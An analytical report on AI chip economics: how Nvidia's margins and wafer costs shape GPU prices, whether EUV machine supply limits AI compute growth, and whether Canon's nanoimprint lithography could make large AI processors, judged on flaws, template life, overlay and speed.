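Higher costs do reach buyers, though sometimes after a delay. Nvidia is absorbing some of the recent increases to honour prices it has already agreed, but it plans new prices for its next financial year. It expects its margin to dip to 71 or 72%. Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan includes about $25 billion for more expensive components, according to Epoch AI. This doesn't mean buyers would benefit from a saving, because in a shortage a seller can raise prices when its costs rise without cutting them when its costs fall.

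A saving could be worth more than 3%, however. Nvidia expects the new prices to bring its margin back to 72 or 73%. If it always aimed for the same percentage margin, its prices would fall by the same percentage as its costs, and free logic dies would make a B200 18% cheaper.

Nvidia probably doesn't set its prices so mechanically. Rasgon and colleagues expect it to charge only about 10% more than it pays for HBM in 2027, whereas a 75% margin would mean charging four times the cost. It therefore seems more accurate to assume that Nvidia's prices change dollar for dollar with its costs, though during a shortage that probably overstates how much of any saving it would pass on.

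### Competition from Google and Amazon

The largest buyers can also avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Google develops its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's own design team develops its Trainium chips with help from outside firms. Both companies still pay for wafers, memory and packaging, as well as their partners' margins. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Amazon lowers its costs further by buying HBM directly instead of through its design partners.

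Cutting Nvidia's margin would save much more than cheaper wafers could. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit makes up 29% of the total cost of a Blackwell data centre. The same budget would buy nearly 19% more racks if Nvidia's margin were 50% instead of about 70%, but only about 1% more if the logic dies were free.

A customer with a good chip of its own can also refuse to pay much more for Nvidia's. So far this has not visibly hurt Nvidia. Its gross margin was 1.4 percentage points higher in the October quarter than a year earlier. When an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, Kress largely avoided the question.

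One reason may be that Google and Amazon need the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia, so they can't quickly make enough chips to end the shortage. Nvidia accounted for 77% of the four designers' spending on components in late 2025.

Large customers can also buy some parts of a Rubin rack themselves. 陳 reports in *零件幾乎都漲！大摩：輝達Vera Rubin機架接近Blackwell兩倍* that Morgan Stanley estimates the rack's price would fall from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million if cloud companies bought the CPU memory directly. They would still have to pay for the memory, so they would save only Nvidia's mark-up.

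### If chips sold near cost

All these percentages come from a period of shortage, and they may be a poor guide to the 2030s, when new lithography methods might reach volume production. By then, memory makers may have built enough factories to bring prices down, and competition may have cut Nvidia's margin. Logic dies would then make up a larger share of a chip's price, even if they cost the same as today.

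The timing also favours the case for cheaper wafers. A slowdown in spending would make compute per dollar more important, and it would also ease the shortage and push prices closer to costs. Cheaper wafers might therefore start to matter when the world most needs cheaper compute.

The table repeats the B200 calculation for lower prices. It covers only the chip, includes the dies lost in packaging and assumes that the seller passes on every dollar saved.

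| Price of the chip | Price cut if logic dies were free | Price cut if wafers cost half as much |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000, as now | 3% | 1.6% |
| $12,800, a gross margin of 50% | 9% | 4% |
| $6,400, the production cost | 18% | 9% |
| $4,570, the production cost with HBM at half price | 25% | 12% |

In the last row, halving the cost of a wafer would increase compute per dollar by about 14%, a worthwhile gain. Chip designers could raise logic's share further by using less memory or a cheaper kind. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia is already testing versions of its planned Rubin Ultra chip with much less HBM because the memory is scarce.

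The company has also announced Rubin CPX, a chip without HBM. It has a single logic die in an ordinary package and 128 GB of memory that costs less than half as much per GB as HBM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Based on the HBM prices Epoch AI used for the B200, the 128 GB would cost less than $960. A large 3 nm die costs about $520, so logic would account for more than a third of their combined cost.

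No company could sell chips at production cost for long, because it also has to pay for chip design and software. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, were 8% of its revenue in the October quarter, or about $2,800 on a $35,000 chip. A B200 priced to cover only its production cost and those expenses would sell for about $9,200, and free logic dies would lower that price by 12%.

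Even if Nvidia sold the B200 for $6,400, cheaper wafers would have little effect on the cost of a whole data centre. At that price, a one-gigawatt Blackwell data centre would cost about $29.6 billion instead of $40.5 billion. The logic dies in its GPUs would make up 1.6% of that, and everything the foundry receives, including payment for packaging and CPUs, would come to about 5%. About $27 billion would still be spent on the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, the networks and the rest of the servers. Those would also have to become much cheaper before the price of a logic wafer made a large difference to the cost of AI compute.

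## The case that factory capacity, not cost, is the limit

The price of a wafer matters less if buyers can't get enough wafers at any price. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on new AI compute will be the number of EUV machines ASML can build (*Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel). If he is right, a rival lithography method could be valuable without being any cheaper, because it would let factories make more chips.

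### From gigawatts to machines

Patel measures compute in gigawatts of power drawn by servers, excluding power lost in cooling and transmission. He estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3 nm process, 6,000 from its 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.

A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which 20 use EUV. If exposing one layer across a whole wafer counts as one pass, the 3 nm wafers need:

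55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes. Patel doesn't break down the remaining 900,000, but even at 20 passes each, the 5 nm wafers would need only 120,000. That leaves between four and five passes for each memory wafer.

He assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and is running 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

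Two million passes therefore take about 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

Chip makers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. A steady rise would add about 430 machines in five years, for a total of roughly 700:

700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year

The 200 gigawatts is what the whole fleet could support in a year. A year's production of 100 machines adds less than 30 gigawatts to that. Patel estimates that 20 to 30 gigawatts of AI compute are currently added each year. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the fleet's capacity.

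### How firm the ceiling is

The arithmetic is correct, but several inputs could be far off. The table changes them one or two at a time, starting from Patel's unrounded figure. The last row assumes that ASML's output keeps growing by 30% a year until 2030, which goes beyond anything the company has announced.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's case: 700 machines, all used for AI, 75 wafers an hour | 207 |
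| AI gets half of the machines' time | 103 |
| AI gets a quarter | 52 |
| 100 wafers an hour | 276 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
| 150 wafers an hour, and AI gets half | 207 |
| About 860 machines instead of 700 | 255 |

Patel himself says AI won't get all the machines, since phones and PCs need advanced chips too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Their share is rising quickly. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), Chiam, Xie and Wang estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

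Patel's throughput figure is harder to accept. Seventy-five wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 that ASML quotes for its current machine. Some of the gap is justified, because many installed machines are older and slower, and critical layers often need a higher dose. But Patel also leaves out future improvements to keep the calculation simple, and ASML's planned upgrades and new models will probably make the fleet considerably faster by 2030.

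A gigawatt is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Patel says Nvidia could run its chips at twice the power per square millimetre but might get only 20% more performance. In that case, the ceiling would double to 400 gigawatts while the world's computing capacity rose by a fifth.

A more basic problem is that AI companies would almost certainly run out of money before they ran out of EUV machines. Patel puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $50 billion, so building 200 gigawatts a year would cost $10 trillion annually, about ten times what he thinks the whole supply chain is spending in 2026.

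There would also be too few factories. Two hundred gigawatts of AI compute would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year. TSMC's output in 2026 is around a tenth of that, judging by the 437,000 wafers that Chiam and colleagues attribute to smartphones, which use most of the wafers that don't go to AI. It would also take 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month. The trade association SEMI (2026) estimates that the whole world can make 4.1 million 300 mm memory wafers a month, including those for flash storage.

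Patel's argument works better as a case for a limit on growth. ASML's latest plans are to make about 65 EUV machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If other products keep the machines they use now and every new one goes to AI, AI could go from adding 25 gigawatts in 2026 to adding about 44 in 2027, 68 in 2028 and 99 in 2029. Growth would slow from about 75% a year to less than 50%. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Nvidia has been doubling its revenue every year. An industry used to that pace would notice a shortage of EUV machines long before it came near 200 gigawatts, unless faster machines made up the difference.

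### What another machine would be worth

Patel prices the 3.5 machines at $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the cost of the data centre they make possible. Recent sales averaged about $270 million a machine, by Tom's Hardware's figures, and at that price the total would be about $950 million. Patel expects factories to still be using some of their 2020 machines in 2030. Spread over ten years of use, the $1.2 billion would come to only about $120 million for each gigawatt.

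An EUV machine can't make chips on its own, however, so anyone who wanted another gigawatt of chips would also have to pay for the other equipment and the building. Patel says EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of a finished 3 nm wafer, and a percentage in the teens for DRAM.

Still, if an EUV machine were the only thing missing, buyers would pay far more than ASML charges. One machine supports about 0.29 gigawatts of data centres a year, worth $14 billion. If 29% of that went to Nvidia as gross profit, as Bernstein estimated for Blackwell, each extra machine would earn Nvidia about $4 billion a year, more than ten times what the machine cost.

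A rival could therefore charge twice as much as ASML and still find customers. It could leave the hardest layers to EUV, because any layer it took over would free EUV machines for other work. If it replaced four of the 20 EUV passes on every 3 nm wafer, it would save 220,000 of the 2 million passes needed for each gigawatt, and the same EUV fleet could support about 12% more chips. Replacing half of the EUV passes on memory wafers would allow about 25% more. In a shortage, the 30 to 40% more wafers that xLight promises from each EUV machine would also be worth much more than the modest cost saving suggests.

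Some evidence suggests that buyers see factory capacity, not cost, as the limit. Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then sell that right once everyone else realizes there aren't enough machines. He doubts ASML would agree.

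Patel thinks a simple, easily scaled rival to current chip-making methods is very unlikely to appear by 2030. He thinks light from particle accelerators could disrupt the industry, but describes the accelerators as massive and very complicated to build.

### What has actually been short

So far, EUV machines have not been the main limit on AI chip production. According to Epoch AI's records, the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 was advanced packaging, in particular TSMC's CoWoS process, which mounts the dies on a thin slice of silicon wiring. The four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded, and by the end of 2025 the four were using 80 to 85% of a larger supply.

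HBM became the bottleneck during 2025. The American designers moved to chips with more memory just as new US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, and by the second half of the year the four companies were taking nearly all the HBM in the world. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Analysts cited in Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* estimate that supply will cover only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027.

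Logic wafers were less of a problem at first, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for them. That became harder in 2026, when most of the leading AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year. They calculate that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI would supply about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia would still need HBM for them.

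TSMC and the memory makers lack cleanroom space, the filtered halls where they make chips, more than anything else. Patel says a factory takes two to three years to build. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. He expects no meaningful new space for memory until late 2027 or 2028, and says that for now "there's nowhere to put the tools". Chiam and colleagues also say lack of space will keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years.

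To get more factory space, Micron agreed in January 2026 to pay $1.8 billion for an existing plant in Taiwan with 27,871 square metres of floor, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chip sector's 'hyper bull' phase driving companies to aggressively accelerate expansion, production* (2026). It plans to expand DRAM production there from the second half of 2027, years sooner than it could in a new building.

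Spending more on equipment doesn't always produce more wafers, either. SEMI expects spending on equipment for memory factories to rise by 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and by another 11% in 2027. But it expects capacity to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Much of the money goes into converting lines to newer, more complicated processes, which may put more memory on each wafer but don't increase the number of wafers.

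So a new lithography machine would add few AI chips in 2026 or 2027, even if it worked perfectly, unless it let a factory process more wafers in the same space. It could do that by eliminating some rounds of multipatterning, which would free deposition and etching equipment.

The shortage should begin to ease in 2027 and 2028. TSMC is building 20 factories, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). It is installing equipment in its second Arizona factory, where it expects to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and it plans to open another 3 nm factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028 (UDN, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). It also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. These factories will all need EUV machines, so Patel expects the bottleneck to move to ASML.

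### Making do with older factories

Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chip makers could get around an EUV shortage by making AI chips on the older 7 nm process, which can work with DUV alone. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. The recent B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion in the same format. Only part of that threefold gain comes from smaller transistors, so a modern chip made on 7 nm might trail the B100 by less than the A100 does.

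Dylan Patel replied that counting operations understates the loss, because large AI models run on many chips at once. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A chip with larger transistors can do less computing, so the model has to run on more chips and more data moves over the slower connections between them.

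As evidence, Patel cites two open models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, which run about 20 times better on Blackwell than on Hopper, the previous generation, when each user receives 100 tokens (word fragments) a second. But he also says both chips are made with the same manufacturing process, so better design and networking must account for most of the gap. Nvidia could carry some of those improvements over to a new 7 nm chip. Patel concedes this, and thinks AI companies might turn to 7 nm if they became desperate enough for compute.

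A lack of spare capacity may be a bigger obstacle than performance. Samsung expects demand to exceed its capacity on every process below 8 nm by 2027 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung's own memory unit pushes its foundry toward a 2027 capacity crunch*). TSMC is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. ASML has warned that it can't meet demand for its machines, including its best DUV models. A 7 nm AI chip would also compete with other AI chips for HBM.

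Memory makers may eventually need less EUV. They hope to stack DRAM cells in many layers on one die, as they already do with flash. Stacking would yield far more memory from each EUV pass, and Patel expects it at the end of the decade or early in the next. Since memory accounts for roughly two fifths of the passes in his calculation, stacking could raise the ceiling considerably, but factories would first have to replace much of their other equipment.

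### Whether ASML can catch up

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the idea of a lasting bottleneck when Dwarkesh Patel put it to him. He said suppliers could expand EUV, logic and memory capacity within two or three years once they saw the demand, and that if TSMC was convinced, ASML would be too. He pointed to CoWoS, where the industry doubled capacity several times in about two years and people stopped talking about the bottleneck.

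Dylan Patel considers packaging a poor comparison because it is much simpler than building EUV machines. An EUV machine contains mirrors from the German company Zeiss, a light source from San Diego and stages that accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity while staying accurate to less than a nanometre. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on the mirrors, and says ASML can't train more quickly. He also thinks the suppliers don't believe the forecasts, so each company in the chain builds a little less than its customer asks for and the shortfall grows at every step.

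Events since then partly support both men. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. Jacobs, in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, reported that the company planned to build 60 or more in 2026 and at least 80 a year after that. In July, ASML (2026) raised its 2026 capacity to about 65, said it would add 30% in 2027 and began looking into another 30% for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines in 2028, two and a half times the output of 2025. Patel had expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 by the end of the decade.

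In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said even those increases would not meet demand in 2027 and 2028. The company was holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said he didn't want to sell everything to the first few customers and have nothing left for the next. An industry official told the newspaper that it was too early to speak of a bottleneck, though one could develop if demand stayed this strong.

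ASML also began a large expansion in Eindhoven in September, but won't finish the first phase until 2029. Until then it is relying partly on upgrades and faster machines, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Faster machines and upgrades may help more than extra production. Making the average machine a third faster would raise the ceiling by a third, whereas building 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030 would give the world about 755 by the end of the decade, 8% more than Patel's 700.

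Shortages of other equipment could also limit factory capacity. Some equipment makers now wait up to 40 months for critical parts (Wang, 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months*). A start-up building a new kind of lithography machine would need precise stages, optics and sensors, and might have to wait behind ASML for them.

The best opportunity for a rival therefore seems to run from about 2028, when the new factories need equipment, until ASML's larger site and faster machines catch up with demand. Substrate's and xLight's 2028 targets are only first steps, which usually come years before volume production, so even a small delay could make either company miss much of the shortage.

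## Can imprinting make large AI processors?

Imprinting would have its best chance during a shortage of EUV machines, when chipmakers would want another way to print fine layers. But a large AI processor is about the hardest chip to imprint, because it fills almost the whole field, has irregular wiring, and can tolerate very few flaws. Canon and its partners have published measurements of flaws, overlay and speed for more than a decade, but most come from test patterns meant for memory chips, which have spare circuits to replace faulty ones.

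### Random flaws

Some flaws appear at random in one field and not in the next. Sreenivasan (2017) explains their causes in *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*. While the resist is liquid, trapped gas can leave a hollow in the template unfilled, and organic vapour from the air can settle on the wafer and repel the resist. Once the resist is hard, pulling the template away can bend features, tear them or make them collapse against their neighbours. To reduce this damage, engineers keep features no more than about 2.5 times as tall as they are wide.

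Sreenivasan, who has worked on the technology at the University of Texas and Canon, says memory makers can accept 1 to 10 flaws per square centimetre, while processors can tolerate only a hundredth to a thousandth as many. Other Canon engineers also say that logic chips, which include processors, must have far fewer flaws than memory (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues (2024), *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces*).

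Canon has made a lot of progress in reducing flaws. In 2017, Sreenivasan reported a density approaching 1 flaw per square centimetre at 80 wafers an hour. In March 2026, Resnick showed 32 measurements taken over five months, and the highest was 0.030 flaws per square centimetre. If the two counts are comparable, the density fell about thirtyfold. The newer test used parallel lines with a half-pitch (the width of a line when the gaps are equally wide) of 20 to 29 nm. Resnick says the result is good enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, a type of flash memory.

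It isn't good enough for a large processor. A die of 800 square millimetres has an area of 8 square centimetres, so one layer with 0.1 killing flaws per square centimetre leaves fewer than half the dies unharmed:

exp(−8 × 0.1) = 45%

The table gives the share of dies that survive the imprinted layers, before any losses from the rest of the process.

| Killing flaws per cm² in each imprinted layer | One imprinted layer | Ten imprinted layers |
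|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | Practically none |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.03 | 79% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 92% |

In the earlier example, a process with 0.09 killing flaws per square centimetre, spread over 100 layers, yields 49% of such dies. If an imprinted layer with 0.03 killing flaws per square centimetre replaced one average layer, the yield would fall to 39%, and the wafer cost per working die would rise by about 26%.

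No single layer of lithography costs enough to make up for that. Dylan Patel's estimate that EUV accounts for 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer works out at 1.4% for each of its 20 EUV layers. Even if imprinting were free, replacing one EUV exposure would pay only if it spoiled fewer than 1.4% of the dies:

−ln(1 − 0.014) / 8 ≈ 0.002 extra killing flaws per cm²

If one imprint replaced three EUV exposures, the limit would be about 0.005. It would be lower in a shortage, because Nvidia could have sold each lost die for far more than the silicon cost. Canon's worst measurement is therefore roughly 6 to 15 times too high.

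Spare cores would make some damaged dies usable, and some of the flaws Canon counts would do no harm. But parallel lines are easy to imprint, and resist could well fill a processor's irregular wiring pattern less evenly.

Electrical tests would settle how many flaws matter, but there are few published results. In a project with Toshiba that ended in 2012, engineers imprinted wires that wound back and forth for 10 metres at a half-pitch of 26 nm, and more than 90% of them worked. Five years later, Sreenivasan knew of no other published electrical data. Ten metres sounds demanding, but the wire covers only about half a square millimetre:

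10 m × 52 nm = 0.52 mm²

A 90% yield on such a small area would be consistent with about 20 fatal defects per square centimetre. The wire would have to be about 15 km long to cover an 800 square millimetre die at the same spacing.

### Flaws in the template

A flaw in an imprint template or an optical mask appears in every field printed from it. The optics shrink a mask's flaws to a quarter of their size, so a speck 20 nm across on the mask would be only 5 nm across on the wafer, usually too small to matter. Imprinting copies the template at full size, so the same speck would print 20 nm across, which is enough to break a 12 nm line.

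Sreenivasan argues that the fourfold reduction has lost much of its value because engineers now add such small correction shapes to optical masks that the finest mask features are less than 1.3 times the size of those on the wafer. The mask maker also has to draw them across 16 times the area. This is a fair point about the work of drawing the pattern, but small flaws on a template are still just as harmful.

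They are also hard to find and repair. Resnick says electron-beam inspection can detect them but is too slow, while optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. Engineers repaired a 32 nm template pattern in 2008, but repair of finer patterns is largely untested. Even new templates may have flaws. For half-pitches below 15 nm, developers have been aiming for fewer than one flaw per square centimetre, which could still leave eight in a full field.

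The template can also pick up flaws in use. A transparent film called a pellicle keeps dust away from the pattern on a DUV mask, and the mask never touches the wafer. An imprint template comes within about 13 to 25 nm of the wafer, the thickness of the residual layer. A larger hard particle gets caught between them and can permanently damage the template.

Engineers from Kioxia and Canon reported in a February 2025 conference abstract (SPIE, *Novel Patterning Technologies*) that the damage comes from shear force and that stiffer particles are more likely to cause it. A thicker residual layer lets larger particles pass without harm but needs a longer etch.

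Canon has taken several steps to keep particles out of its machine. *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) describes heat-treated ceramic parts that shed only 0.3% as many particles as untreated ones, a curtain of moving air around the template and wafer, and a charged plate that draws particles away from the template. Kioxia has developed a way to remove particles from the template inside the machine (Kioxia, *14nm Half-pitch Direct Patterning with Nanoimprint Lithography*, 2020). By 2017, Canon's machine was adding one particle for every 1,250 wafers. Resnick now reports one for every 2,500 on several imprint stations.

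Particles that arrive on the wafer may be a bigger problem. In a 25-wafer test that Resnick and Choi describe, 61% of the flaws came from the layer underneath. In 2024, Canon's Ifuku said that most flaws in the company's evaluation were already on the incoming wafers, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*. He presented this as good news because the factory could clean the wafers before imprinting. But a chip goes through dozens of rounds of deposition and etching, and any of them could leave a hard particle that damages the template.

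### One flaw, every die

Resnick puts the life of a template at 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers, with an increase of 0.1 flaws per square centimetre. A full field covers 8.58 square centimetres, so the template is worn out when it has picked up about one flaw:

0.1 × 8.58 ≈ 0.9

This limit makes sense for memory. A field holds several memory dies, so the flaw affects only one of them, and a spare circuit may replace the damaged part. But an 800 square millimetre processor takes up 93% of the field. If a fatal flaw falls on it, every processor made with that template is useless.

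If the machine added one particle for every 2,500 wafers and each particle caused a fatal flaw, only 45% of templates would get through 2,000 wafers undamaged. A factory that used every template for that long without checking it would lose about 30% of its large dies to this one layer.

Frequent inspections would nearly solve the problem. If the factory inspected a printed wafer after every lot of 25 and found any repeating flaw, it would lose at most 25 wafers in every 2,500, or 1%. If it caught the flaw before etching, it could save those wafers by stripping the resist and printing them again. But the inspection would have to find one tiny flaw in a whole field, and templates would have to last as long as Canon says.

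Reports of template life differ enormously:

| Reported | Source | Template life in wafers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Resnick and Choi | 325 | 1.1 flaws per cm² |
| 2018 | Hamaya and colleagues | Up to 3,125 | Contact-hole test pattern |
| 2025 | Koch and Patel | About 50 | Customer trials, flaw limit not stated |
| 2026 | Resnick | 2,000 | 0.1 added flaws per cm² |

The 2018 result comes from *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018). *Half pitch 14 nm direct pattering with Nanoimprint lithography* (Imamura, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reports about the same life. Koch and Patel base their much lower figure on customers who have tried the machine, and say an optical mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers.

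Customers may have used dirtier wafers, finer patterns or a stricter limit on flaws. Canon's figures come from its own tests of a machine it sells. The customers would benefit from a cheap alternative to EUV, so they have little reason to exaggerate the machine's problems.

The difference greatly affects how much inspection a factory needs. At 25 wafers an hour, one imprint station would use up a template that lasts 50 wafers in two hours. Koch and Patel say inspecting a template takes about that long, so a four-station machine would need four inspection tools working constantly. A template that lasted 2,000 wafers would run for 80 hours, making a two-hour inspection a small burden.

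A factory that imprinted one layer on 100,000 wafers a month would need 50 templates a month at Canon's figure and 2,000 at the customers' figure. Making 2,000 would take Canon's copying tool 500 hours, even at its target speed of four an hour.

Micron, which has tested imprinting for years, still considered flaws the biggest problem in February 2025. Its engineer Tomohiro Iwaki reported many flaws, both random and repeating, and short template life (Hogan 2025, *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives*). He said reducing flaws would also make templates last longer. Resnick's five-month results are newer, but Micron does not appear to have confirmed them on its own wafers.

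### Overlay

A projection machine can adjust its lenses or mirrors to fit the pattern to the layer below. An imprint machine has to change the shape of the template or the wafer instead, within about a second.

Microscopes measure the sideways and lengthwise errors at the moiré marks in the four corners of the field more than 500 times a second. The machine uses these eight measurements to calculate how to correct the template's alignment and shape. It moves the wafer to correct any shift or rotation, and the sixteen actuators squeeze the template to correct its width, its height and any skew or taper. The machine has to wait until the template is flat before it starts, because bending distorts the pattern.

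Measurements at the corners of a field can't show whether its sides bow outwards or inwards. To find such distortions, engineers print a wafer with many marks and measure it outside the machine. If the same distortion appears on every wafer, the machine can correct it with a laser steered by mirrors. Resnick and Choi say the laser heats the wafer, while Koch and Patel say it heats the template. A correction of 1 nm across a field of silicon takes a temperature change of only about a hundredth of a degree.

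In a test on a wafer with real device patterns, the method reduced the errors from a bow in the field to less than 1.3 nm. The heating took half a second in Canon's simulation, so it could happen while the resist was filling the template. But the method can correct only distortions that engineers already know about. ASML's machines have a second stage that measures one wafer while the machine exposes another, and Koch and Patel say these machines read ten times as many marks. The machines can therefore correct distortions that differ from wafer to wafer.

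Canon's published results have improved well beyond its 4 nm specification. The figures below are for an imprinted layer on top of one printed by another machine. A processor would need this combination because many of its layers would still be printed optically.

| Published | Source | Overlay error |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Resnick and Choi, average of three wafers | 4.0 nm |
| 2018 | Hamaya and colleagues | 3.4 nm |
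| 2026 | Resnick, average | 2.4 nm |
| 2026 | Resnick, best wafer | 2.2 nm |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, two EUV machines | About 0.9 nm |

The 2026 results may be years old, because a chart label suggests that Canon measured the best wafer in December 2021. Canon measured 96 points per field, including fields cut off by the edge of the wafer, and a DUV immersion machine had patterned the layer underneath. Overlay figures conventionally cover about 99.7% of points, so a few points can have much larger errors. The largest error on Canon's best wafer was 6.3 nm.

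Imprinting is more accurate when the same machine prints both layers. In 2018 Canon reached an error of 2.1 nm in one direction and 1.9 nm in the other, still about twice what Patel and colleagues give for two separate EUV machines.

By the one-tenth rule, a 12 nm line allows about 1.2 nm of error, half of Canon's recent average. Some memory layers tolerate more. *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for critical DRAM layers at 15 to 20% of the half-pitch. At 12 nm that would be 1.8 to 2.4 nm, which Canon's best wafer would meet. A processor maker who already gets 0.9 nm from EUV has little reason to accept that much error.

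Overlay seems easier to fix than template damage. ASML has shown that optical machines can keep overlay errors below 1 nm, and Koch and Patel think Canon could get closer to that by measuring more marks, though it might have to redesign much of its machine. On several kinds of wafer that imitate the structure of real devices, Kioxia's *Evaluation of alignment accuracy for nanoimprint lithography* reports sufficiently strong and accurate alignment signals.

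### Speed

An imprint machine spends most of its time waiting. Filling the template and aligning it, which happen together, take 65 to 70% of the cycle, according to Sreenivasan. The machine prints about 100 fields one after another, so every extra tenth of a second per field adds 10 seconds to each wafer. Resnick and Choi give these figures:

| Filling time per field | Wafers an hour, one station | Wafers an hour, four stations |
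|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 15 | 60 |
| 1.2 seconds | 17 | 68 |
| 1.1 seconds | 20 | 80 |

If the filling time is too short, gas remains in some of the hollows and leaves unfilled gaps. In Resnick and Choi's tests, the number of gaps stayed level as the filling time fell to 1.1 seconds, then rose at 1.0 second. Most of the gaps were in large features, such as alignment marks in the strips between dies. Large features fill slowly, so Canon redesigns them as groups of smaller ones.

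The resist's chemistry involves a similar compromise. Fujifilm, which is developing imprint resists, says in an SPIE conference abstract that fluorine compounds help the template come away cleanly but slow the spread of the resist. Canon has tried thinning the resist with a solvent so the drops spread further before the template touches them. The machine puts drops on several fields in advance, which gives the solvent time to evaporate.

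Hamaya and colleagues reached 90 wafers an hour on four stations in 2018 by dispensing resist on several fields at once. The current rating is 100 wafers an hour, or 25 per station. Sreenivasan warns that a throughput figure means little unless engineers also measure the flaws on wafers printed at that speed. Canon does not appear to have published a flaw measurement for 100 wafers an hour, and Resnick gives no speed for the five-month test that found at most 0.030 flaws per square centimetre.

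One station could never keep up with an EUV machine. At 20 wafers an hour, each field takes 1.8 seconds, of which 1.1 are for filling. Even if the resist filled the template instantly, the other 0.7 seconds would limit the station to about 51 wafers an hour:

3,600 / (100 × 0.7) ≈ 51

A factory can make up for this with more stations. Matching an EUV machine's 220 wafers an hour would take nine stations at the current rating. Canon lists a two-station unit as 2.7 by 6.6 metres, so the five units needed would cover about 89 square metres, which is a drawback when cleanroom space is short. Each station also needs its own template. Resnick and Choi found that distortion differed by less than 0.7 nm between two stations and between two templates. That is small compared with Canon's overlay error, but 0.7 nm would be more than half of a 1.2 nm allowance.

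Still, speed is the least serious of the three problems. If a factory doubled the filling time to 2.2 seconds, a four-station machine would process about 50 wafers an hour. At a tenth of the price of an EUV machine, it would still cost less than half as much per wafer:

0.1 × 220 / 50 = 0.44

But waiting longer might not help much. The number of unfilled gaps had already levelled off at 1.1 seconds, and extra time does not fix problems caused by particles or torn resist.

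### Which layers it could take

Under the one-tenth rule, an overlay error of 4 nm allows features of about 40 nm. The best DUV machines can already print those in a single exposure. Canon itself is about to sell two new optical machines with the same 4 nm overlay. One uses 248 nm light and processes 400 wafers an hour, according to IT之家's *佳能发布 KrF 半导体光刻机 FPA-6400ES6a*. The other uses 193 nm light and processes up to 235 an hour (*Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026)). Imprinting has little advantage on layers that these machines can print.

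The 2.4 nm average from Resnick's talk would allow features of about 24 nm. Imprinting would then cover a more useful range, because DUV needs multipatterning for anything below roughly 36 nm. In 2024, Micron's Iwaki similarly placed imprinting between DUV and EUV, with a smallest pitch of 40 nm. On a processor, this range would include some of the middle levels of wiring and the vias between them, but not the finest levels next to the transistors.

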